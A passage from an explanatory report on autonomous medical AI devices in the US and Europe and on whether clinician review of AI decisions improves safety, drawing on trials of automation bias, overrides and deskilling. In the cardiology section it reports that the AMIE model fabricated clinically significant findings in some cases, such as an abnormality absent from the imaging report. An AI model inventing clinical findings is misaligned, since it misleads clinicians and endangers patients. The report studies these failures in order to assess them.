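Once the device type existed, other companies could claim equivalence to a lawful product. A second eye screening system, EyeArt, received clearance in 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. AEYE Health then obtained clearance for a system that works with a handheld camera. Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* gives the company's figures of 92% to 93% sensitivity and 89% to 94% specificity, with a result for more than 99% of patients. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care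 screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reported three prospective studies of the system in over 1,200 patients. Most of the researchers work for AEYE Health.

The maker of IDx-DR has also tested a handheld version, LumineticsGo. It uses one image per eye instead of two and covers less of the retina, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. A cheaper camera may bring screening to more clinics, but it also gives the software less image data, so we can't assume the handheld version is as accurate as the original.

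Outside eye care, it is harder to tell which devices act autonomously. In April 2026 TytoCare announced a De Novo authorization for software that detects a bulging eardrum, a possible sign of infection. Innolitics' *The First AI Otoscope* (2026) describes it as an over-the-counter diagnostic aid, so a parent could use it at home with no clinician present. But TytoCare claims only that the software helps with a diagnosis, whereas IDx-DR issues one.

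All these eye studies measured accuracy, not whether the devices saved anyone's sight. Even so, they provide more evidence than most AI devices have. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial. Three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions.

### Automated insulin dosing

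IDx-DR tells a doctor what it found. An automated insulin system changes the patient's treatment, many times a day, while the patient works or sleeps. It consists of three connected parts, which may come from different companies:

- A *continuous glucose monitor*, a sensor worn on the body, estimates the glucose level every few minutes.
- A *controller*, which is software, compares the readings with a target and calculates how much insulin to give.
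- An *insulin pump* delivers that amount under the skin.

The controller adjusts insulin autonomously, increasing the flow when glucose is rising and reducing or stopping it when glucose is heading too low. A clinician prescribes the system and helps choose the settings but does not approve individual doses. With many products, the patient must still enter meals into the system, because insulin takes time to act and the sensor can detect a meal only after glucose has begun to rise.

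Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness within hours, so the controller needs safeguards against miscalculated doses. Makers typically cap how much insulin the controller may deliver without the user's involvement. Alarms warn of low glucose, a blocked pump or a lost signal. If the sensor stops sending readings, the controller cannot check whether its last decision was right, so it switches to a cautious preset rate or hands control back to the user.

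These alarms go first to the patient, not to a doctor. The human on the loop is the person with diabetes, who may be asleep, so the fallback has to be safe even if nobody responds.

Automated insulin-dosing systems were at first available only for type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin. In August 2024 the FDA cleared the first one for type 2, the much more common form, by extending the permitted use of Insulet's SmartAdjust controller. The agency reviewed a study in which 289 adults with type 2 diabetes used the system for 13 weeks. Their blood sugar control improved compared with before the study, in every demographic group. The researchers recorded high and low blood sugar and skin irritation, mostly mild to moderate, but no serious harm related to the technology.

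The study compared participants with their own earlier results, not with a group that kept its usual treatment. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from wearing a sensor or from the extra attention that people get in a study. The absence of serious harm is reassuring, but the study was too small to rule out uncommon harms. When a study of 289 people records no events of a given kind, the true rate could still be about 1% over the same period, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of participants. If millions of adults used the device, 1% would be tens of thousands of people. Detecting rarer failures requires monitoring after the device is sold.

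Insulet used the 510(k) route because its controller was already on the market for type 1 diabetes. The company still needed clinical data, because adults with type 2 diabetes tend to need different amounts of insulin and often take other diabetes drugs.

### UpDoc, insulin advice by conversation

On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. The app tells patients how much insulin to take next but does not control a pump. Patients can talk to it or type.

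A clinician sets up a treatment plan in a web portal, specifying the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose and what should happen if the patient reports certain symptoms. The patient then logs readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin actually taken. Cloud software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings, and the app gives it to the patient. These details come from the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

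The clinician has approved the plan but not the new dose, so the function is autonomous under the definition used here. On Liu and Liu's scale, UpDoc fits A3 better than A4 because it cannot depart from the clinician's plan, although it resembles A4 in managing treatment over months.

A second document, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, is the company's own summary. It gives more detail on the limits:

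- By default a single adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20%, though the clinician can choose another limit.
- Increases can happen every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin.
- Decreases can happen daily, and repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.
- If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not mention, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

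Under the default limit, a patient on 20 units could go to 24 at the next adjustment but not to 30. Because the limit applies to each adjustment separately, four increases of 20% could more than double the dose in less than two weeks at the shortest interval. The maximum dose in the clinician's plan stops a longer climb, so a clinician who sets it carelessly removes the main protection.

#### What the FDA reviewed

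The FDA cleared UpDoc because it found the app substantially equivalent to the d-Nav System, an earlier product that also calculates insulin doses from a clinician's instructions. Both are classified as a "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", the device type the FDA uses for drug-dose calculators. Under "Clinical Studies", the FDA's summary reads only "Not applicable", and the company's reads "No clinical testing was performed". The agency also reviewed the software's documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use it safely.

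Those tests matter because the main novelty is how patients enter data. Users of d-Nav typed on a keypad, while UpDoc users can speak to an "agent". Neither summary mentions a language model, so any claim that one runs the conversation comes from the company and is not supported by the FDA's account of what it cleared.

The dose calculation is clearly rule-based. UpDoc's predetermined change control plan lists changes the company may make without a new submission, and every such change must keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The plan allows new languages, new ways of entering data, and even a higher ceiling on the doses that clinicians can configure, but it does not allow the company to replace the rules with a model that could produce different doses from the same inputs.

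The main strength of this design is that the conversation plays no part in calculating the dose, but a misrecorded reading can still make the dose wrong. If a patient says "one hundred and eighteen" and the app records 180, the rules will correctly calculate the dose for 180. The change plan requires data imported from new sources to match manually entered values exactly, but the FDA's summary gives no error rate for spoken readings. It also omits the number of people in the usability tests.

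According to the company's summary, the lock for unlisted symptoms reduces the risk of inappropriate dosing. This is plausible, since a patient who is vomiting should not receive a routine increase, but it is based on the company's reasoning about the design, not on results from patients. A clinical study could have measured how often the app locks and whether patients then contact anyone.

Insulet's controller and UpDoc were both cleared through the 510(k) route, but with very different evidence. Insulet sought clearance for a new group of patients and submitted a study of 289 of them. UpDoc claimed the same use and the same kind of patient as an existing product, d-Nav, and relied on equivalence instead of a trial. The equivalence claim is stronger for UpDoc's dosing rules than for its voice interface, which d-Nav did not have.

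### Normal scans and skin lesions in Europe

European companies have instead mostly automated the decision that an image is normal. Most screening images are normal, so a program that can safely remove some of them from radiologists' workload saves time without diagnosing any disease.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports on some chest X-rays without a clinician's approval. If it rules out any finding that would need action, it writes the report and no radiologist looks at the image. It sends every other X-ray to a radiologist. ChestLink received a CE mark, which is required to sell a device in the European Union, in 2022. It is in Class IIb, the second-highest of Europe's four risk classes. The imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*, and ChestLink remains on the market.

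*First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement* describes how Oxipit introduces its software at a hospital in three stages. Oxipit first runs the software on the hospital's old X-rays to see how many it could handle. The software then reports on new X-rays while radiologists and Oxipit's own medical staff check the results. It works alone only after both stages are complete. This process gives each hospital evidence from its own patients, which a certificate or a study from elsewhere cannot provide.

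The best-known independent test, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, compared the software with radiologists' routine reports in Denmark. The test used ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. The software classified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays as abnormal, against 72.3% for the radiologists' reports, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. The software missed one critical case, a patient with a faint sign of pneumonia.

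The comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because a radiologist who treated most normal X-rays as suspicious would also miss very little. The software achieved its high sensitivity by flagging X-rays very readily. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%), and the other 309 would still have gone to a radiologist.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) lists the 28% as the share of all X-rays that the software sorted on its own. By the counts in the paper's table, though, the software would have reported 130 of the 1,529 X-rays alone, which is 8.5%. Ten of those 130 were abnormal, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong.

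That error rate is high because 72% of the X-rays in the sample were abnormal. If only 10% of 1,000 patients had an abnormal X-ray, software with the same accuracy would clear about 253 X-rays, one of them wrongly. A hospital with many very sick patients would therefore save less time with ChestLink, and a larger share of ChestLink's "normal" reports would be wrong.

Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of such systems and concluded that the systems are ready for clinical practice, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They rated five of the studies, including the Danish one, at high risk of bias. The only large study under real working conditions was by the review's first author, and it reported no false alarms in more than 575,000 X-rays. Safety also evidently varies between systems. In another study, with about a million X-rays, the software handled 99.8% of the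 images alone but missed a third of the abnormal ones.

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* describes a study in which researchers set a chest X-ray tool to miss 0.1%, 1% or 2% of the X-rays with notable findings. At those settings, it could clear 24.5%, 47.1% or 52.7% of the unremarkable ones, respectively. But when the researchers matched the tool's overall sensitivity to that of the radiologists' reports, it missed more critical cases. Plesner suggested that this is because the software, unlike radiologists, doesn't take the patient's situation into account.

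#### Mammograms and moles

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a Class IIb certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist involved. The certificate covers only organized screening programs, not women who have symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). European programs have every mammogram read twice, and Vara estimates that about 97% are normal. Any mammogram the software does not clear goes to at least one radiologist. Constantin notes that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the software. The study may show that the software reads mammograms well, but it does not directly measure what happens when nobody else reads them.

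Skin Analytics, a British company, makes DERM, which assesses skin lesions for signs of cancer. A health worker photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and the software classifies it by the most serious condition it detects signs of. A service can discharge patients whose lesions DERM classifies as benign without a dermatologist's review. In 2025, DERM was certified in Europe as a Class III device, the highest risk class. In May of that year NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments, conditionally recommended using it for three years while hospitals gather more evidence, including on how well it works on black and brown skin.

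A false "normal" from any of these three products is harder to correct than one from IDx-DR. The FDA relied on the fact that a patient with diabetes should return in a year. A woman with a missed breast cancer may wait two or three years for her next mammogram, and someone with a missed shadow on the lung or a missed melanoma may have no next appointment. This is a good reason to demand higher sensitivity from software that clears people without a yearly repeat than from software that screens them every year.

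### What authorized systems have in common

The products differ in technology and in how well their makers have tested them, but regulators let each one act alone on similar terms.

| System | What it may decide alone | Who gets the cases it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Whether one eye disease is present above a set severity | An eye specialist |
| SmartAdjust | How much insulin the pump delivers | The patient, through alarms |
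| UpDoc | The next insulin dose, within a clinician's plan | The patient's clinician or urgent care |
| ChestLink | That a chest X-ray needs no action | A radiologist |
| Vara | That a screening mammogram is clearly normal | At least one radiologist |
| DERM | Which skin lesions look benign | A dermatologist |

Each device has a narrow task. IDx-DR checks for one disease in people who already have diabetes, using photographs from a particular camera. Because the task is narrow, it is possible to define a correct answer and recruit the right patients for a trial.

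Each device also has *bounded outputs*. IDx-DR can give one of two diagnoses, or none, and UpDoc can only give instructions that the clinician's plan allows. The maker can list every possible output in advance and work out what harm each could do if it were wrong.

*Tested thresholds* are less consistent across devices. IDx-DR had to meet targets set before its trial began. The chest X-ray studies show how setting a threshold to save more work also means missing more disease. UpDoc has firm dose limits, but its FDA summary includes no clinical test of whether those limits produce good results. Authorization of an autonomous function therefore doesn't prove that it was tested on patients.

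The last condition is *a route to a clinician*. It works best when cases are passed on by default, as with ChestLink, which automatically sends a radiologist any X-ray it does not clear. UpDoc's route is weaker because patients have to seek care themselves when the app advises it. Insulin pumps depend even more on the patient, so they have a fallback that works without anyone's help.

General-purpose language models, such as those behind popular chatbots, have neither a narrow task nor bounded outputs. A person can ask about a rash, then a drug dose, then chest pain, and the model can answer each in any words. Weissman and colleagues found that instructing a model to stay within certain limits does not reliably keep it within them.

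Without those two conditions, a tested threshold is hard to define. Researchers can measure a model's accuracy on a set of medical questions, but a sensitivity of 87% is meaningful only for a stated disease in a stated patient group. The model may also give different answers to the same question, and its developer may replace it a few months after the test. IDx had to lock its software for the trial and specify which later changes could affect safety.

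A way to reach a clinician is the easiest condition to add. A chatbot can already tell a patient to see a doctor, but this doesn't notify a doctor. A clinic could connect the same model to its own staff, so that a nurse receives the conversation and calls the patient back.

A company could supply the other conditions too by building a medical product around a model and restricting what the model does. It might let the model collect a patient's symptoms and readings while fixed rules choose the dose, as UpDoc's do. The company would then have to show that the model correctly records what patients tell it. If the company also wanted the model to choose the dose, it would need evidence about the doses, and showing that the model is equivalent to a calculator with fixed rules would be a poor substitute.

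## Whether human review and override make decisions safer

Each of the systems above refers some cases to a person. A regulator could go further and require a clinician to approve every case. The clinician would catch some of the software's mistakes but could also reject correct decisions, so review helps patients only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the software errs at a rate *e*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct decisions. The errors that remain are the ones the reviewer misses plus the ones the reviewer creates:

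final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review lowers the error rate only when *e* times *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) times *f*.

Suppose software decides 10,000 prescription renewals and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors (*c* = 50%) but wrongly overrides 1.5% of the correct decisions (*f* = 1.5%). The reviewer therefore fixes 100 of the 200 wrong decisions and introduces 147 new errors among the 9,800 correct ones. That leaves 247 wrong decisions, so review raises the error rate from 2% to about 2.5%.

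This reviewer is not especially careless. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small *f* does a lot of damage. With worse software, the same reviewer would be valuable:

| Software's error rate | Error rate after review (*c* = 50%, *f* = 1.5%) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 6.4% |

The break-even point is an error rate of about 2.9%, so a reviewer who made a product safer at launch could make it less safe once the product has improved for a few years.

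The formula counts all errors equally, but some are more harmful than others. In the 2% example, review would still be worthwhile if the errors it removed were on average about one and a half times as harmful as those it added. A pharmacist who stops a tenfold overdose and sometimes delays a harmless renewal is probably doing good. The shares *c* and *f* also tend to move together. Both are zero for a reviewer who approves every decision, and both usually rise as a reviewer becomes more suspicious.

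### How many errors clinicians catch

In the summer of 2025, researchers asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

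The scores cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was closer to 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't know how many of the flawed cases these physicians would have solved unaided.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, allows a rough estimate of *c* and *f*. Twenty-seven radiologists saw 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product, and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists corrected gives *c*, and the share of correct suggestions that they did not follow gives *f*.

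| Radiologists | *c* | *f* | Errors in the suggestions | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 30% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 30% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 30% | 29% |

Only the most experienced group improved on the suggestions, and only slightly. These values should not be applied to a real product, because the suggestions came from the experimenters, their error rate was very high, and neighboring BI-RADS categories are partly a matter of judgment, which probably inflates *f*. Still, the experiment shows that a wrong suggestion can strongly sway even an expert who would otherwise have been right. It therefore provides direct evidence from medicine for the FDA's concern about automation bias, which Cooley criticized as thinly supported.

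Pathologists have done better. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. They switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12 observations, or 0.2%. In 81 others, they agreed with a wrong AI diagnosis but had also been wrong without it. The low figure is encouraging about automation bias but not about *c*, because reviewers can miss the AI's errors without trusting it too much if the cases it gets wrong are also hard for them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

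Interface design can raise *c*. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating, derived from three other language models, for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small.

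Explaining AI advice to clinicians has a weaker record of making decisions safer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of that advice did not eliminate the effect. This result casts doubt on the reasoning behind the decision-support exemption.

### How often clinicians reject good decisions

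Researchers have studied how often reviewers reject right answers (*f*) less than how often they catch wrong ones (*c*), although *f* matters more when the software is accurate. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports both kinds of mistake. Physicians ranked answers by how willing they were to rely on them. When OpenAI's o3 model could use tools, they trusted 23.9% of its wrong answers and distrusted 4.6% of its right ones. For a version without tools, they trusted 27.4% of the wrong answers and distrusted 52.9% of the right ones.

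If distrust always led to an override, and every override of a wrong answer produced the right one, *c* for the first version would be about 76% and *f* 4.6%, so review would help whenever the model erred in more than about 6% of cases. For the second version, the break-even error rate would be about 42%. The counts in the paper imply that both models were wrong in most of these cases, so under these assumptions review would have improved the results of both, though the same reviewers would have worsened the results of software with a 2% error rate.

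Experienced doctors can also give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by a standard measure, yet its help did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar's team called this "automation neglect". The help was most useful when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain. He proposed that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, which resembles the delegated autonomy that Jia and colleagues suggest.

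*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from a trial with real patients in Kenya. The trial tested a tool that reads notes written by clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. Kenyan family physicians later reviewed 1,000 red-alert outputs and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the reviewers judged the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

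Even if the officers responded badly to every output that the reviewers did not rate safe, they must also have responded badly to at least 634 of the 918 that they did rate safe. This suggests that *f* can be large outside the laboratory, although ignoring advice is not quite the same as overruling an autonomous decision. When an officer ignores advice, the patient gets the officer's own plan, which may be adequate.

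*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) contains the largest record of real overrides. It covers 389 radiologists at a US hospital system who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs as the hospitals introduced FDA-cleared software that flags suspected clots. The radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% by the second.

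The drop could mean that the radiologists learned when the software was right, or that they stopped checking. It is impossible to tell which from the data, because nobody independently established who was right in each disagreement. Some patients had another scan within 30 days. Among those for whom a radiologist had first diagnosed a clot and the software had not, both the radiologist and the software found no clot in 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

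Radiologists also differed greatly, with some rejecting half of the flags and others almost none, even after years of use. When a hospital requires "a radiologist's review," the review it gets therefore depends heavily on who is on duty. The study also shows why an agreement rate, such as the one between physicians and software in Utah's prescribing pilot, reveals little about *c*, since reviewers who never look will agree every time.

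### Whether the pair beats the software alone

Most trials test whether AI helps doctors. Regulators deciding whether to require a doctor's approval need to know whether a doctor's review improves the software's decisions, which requires comparing reviewed decisions with those the software makes alone.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, compared 101 US generalist physicians, with and without AI, against AI systems alone. Each physician wrote plans for six cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. They used conventional references for two cases, a chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the remaining two. Access to AI improved their plans, but the assisted physicians still scored lower than many AI systems alone. The chat records showed that they often left out good advice the model had given them. Had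 they included all of it, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and the model's own answers.

The scoring may favor the software somewhat. The researchers used language models to generate the list of possible actions, and their automatic grader was strict about anything a plan did not state outright. A busy doctor may leave out routine counseling that a model lists by default. The AI systems were not safe either, with potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system.

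More than 80% of those severe errors were omissions, such as a test that the system never suggested. This weakens the case for approval as a safeguard, because a clinician who approves or rejects each order sees only what the software proposed. To catch an omission, the clinician would have to work through the case again, and there is rarely time for that during approval.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked with a customized GPT-4 system. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who consulted it after forming their own view scored 82%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results and 90% according to its abstract, not significantly more than either group that used it. The trial therefore shows no sign that adding clinicians improved on the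 AI's performance, and no clear evidence that it reduced it.

The same trial provides some evidence of how AI performs as the reviewer. After clinicians read the AI's second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

These results extend an earlier trial that showed the pattern Gottlieb described. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it did not differ significantly, while the model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. Later studies have mostly overturned the finding that the model did not significantly help physicians, but not the finding that it outscored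 unassisted physicians when used alone. *AI Consilium* reports that physicians with GPT-4 did better in a subsequent trial on managing patients, though they took longer and did not clearly outperform the model alone. It also cites 2026 meta-analyses in which AI-assisted clinicians did better on average than unassisted ones on several measures of diagnosis, though the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

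A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments from many fields, suggests that the benefit of combining people with AI depends on which of them is more accurate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the meta-analysis that the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The combinations gained 0.46 where people were more accurate than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was more accurate.

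We would expect this pattern from the arithmetic. If the software is right more often than the reviewer, then when only one of them is right, it is usually the software. A reviewer who always insists on their own answer raises the error rate to their own. The reviewer can improve on the software only if they know when to defer to it.

#### Where clinicians made the result better

The best evidence for keeping a clinician comes from difficult cases where the doctor can detect something the software cannot. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, Google's experimental medical model. Specialists who did not know which cardiologist had used AMIE found clinically significant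 errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

The cardiologists also caught serious mistakes by AMIE, reporting a probable clinically significant fabrication in 6.5% of cases. In one, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that did not appear in the imaging report, and withdrew the claim when a cardiologist questioned it. In another, AMIE did not have the dates of two conflicting measurements of heart function and concluded that one must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests.

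An autonomous system would have acted on those errors. But the 6.5% includes only the fabrications that the cardiologists noticed, so it doesn't give us *c*. The trial also did not compare the assisted cardiologists with AMIE alone.

In *HeartAgent* (2026), cardiologists using the software did better than either the cardiologists or the software alone. Across 100 hospital notes, the software included the correct diagnosis among its first three 59.7% of the time, a team of two cardiologists 65.0%, and the cardiologists with the software 77.3%. This fits Vaccaro's pattern, since the doctors were more accurate than the software, but two cardiologists are a very small sample. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), AMIE and the human raters performed about equally, with correct first diagnoses in 83.0% and 83.7% of cases, and the raters' lists improved after they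 saw AMIE's answer.

Breast screening provides much stronger evidence. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists should read the images. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and that both had a specificity of 98.5%. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse with AI.

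MASAI shows that AI can safely replace some second readings of mammograms, but a radiologist still read every image in the trial. The trial therefore did not test whether AI can safely replace the only remaining human reading, which Vara's certificate allows for clearly normal mammograms.

### What ignored medication alerts reveal

For decades, hospitals have used software that checks prescriptions and warns the prescriber. Here the software checks a person's decision, rather than a person checking the software's, but the alerts show what happens to people's attention when most warnings are unimportant. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, depending on the health system. At one medical center, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review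 classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it with a quarter as many alerts.

If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a doctor who overrides most of them is acting sensibly. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that this habit can carry over to the alerts that matter. The same paper cites reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors from this kind of software, so people pay attention to some warnings.

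Clinicians override more selective alerts less often, though the rate varies by specialty. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a study of warnings based on a patient's genes, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate was 4% among emergency clinicians and 52% among family and internal medicine doctors.

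An alert's effect also depends on how much authority it carries. A hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* used three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0%, too few to be much of a safeguard. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so authority alone does not explain the gap.

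A clinician who approves an AI's decisions all day faces a similar problem. If the software is right 98% of the time, 49 of every 50 checks find no error, so the reviewer can get into the habit of approving.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Review also depends on the clinician's ability to make the decision unaided. That ability may decline as clinicians rely on software, in which case *c* would fall over time even if the software never changed.

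The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for polyps and AI can mark suspected ones on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centers in the three months before and after the centers introduced it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% after.

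The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI. The two groups of patients differed in sex and in how many were sedated, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. They did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 28 years, so reduced attention may be a better explanation than lost ability.

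Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the effect in a later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but once they lost it, their detection rate was not significantly different from before.

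For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval allows for a modest decline but not for one as large as the Polish estimate. The comparison is imperfect because the studies counted different things and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later independent work, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

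Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is "no established solution". Deskilling is a plausible risk that nobody has yet measured well. The doctors in these studies all kept performing colonoscopies themselves. A clinician who only approves software's decisions would get much less practice, a situation these studies don't cover.

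### Whether test cases predict live care

Most of these experiments used written cases or stored images, which differ from a clinic in ways that affect *e*, *c* and *f*. Researchers plant errors in a third or half of the recommendations, while a good product might err in 2%. Participants who see several absurd suggestions in an hour may become more suspicious than a doctor who sees one a month. But a doctor with a real patient can ask another question and has more reason to care about the answer.

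Written cases also make software that works alone look more capable than it is. In the comparisons above, someone had already questioned the patient, chosen the tests and written down what mattered. An autonomous system in live care has to get that information itself or depend on records that may be incomplete, as AMIE did when it lacked the test dates.

The gains from AI often shrink in practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors reached a correct diagnosis in 75% of simulated consultations with AI and 65% without. In the Kenyan trial, with 9,691 real patients, treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment, the estimate slightly favored AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could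 easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Yet the expert reviewers in Kenya gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with AI. According to Agweyu and colleagues, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of a very similar tool that covered 39,849 visits in the same clinics, also found better documentation and fewer errors. So decisions that look better to reviewers do not guarantee a measurable difference in patients' health within two weeks.

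Even trials with real patients can overstate the benefit of AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. When Zhou's hospital tried such a system in routine use, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with it and 41.8% without, and the hospital did not keep the system.

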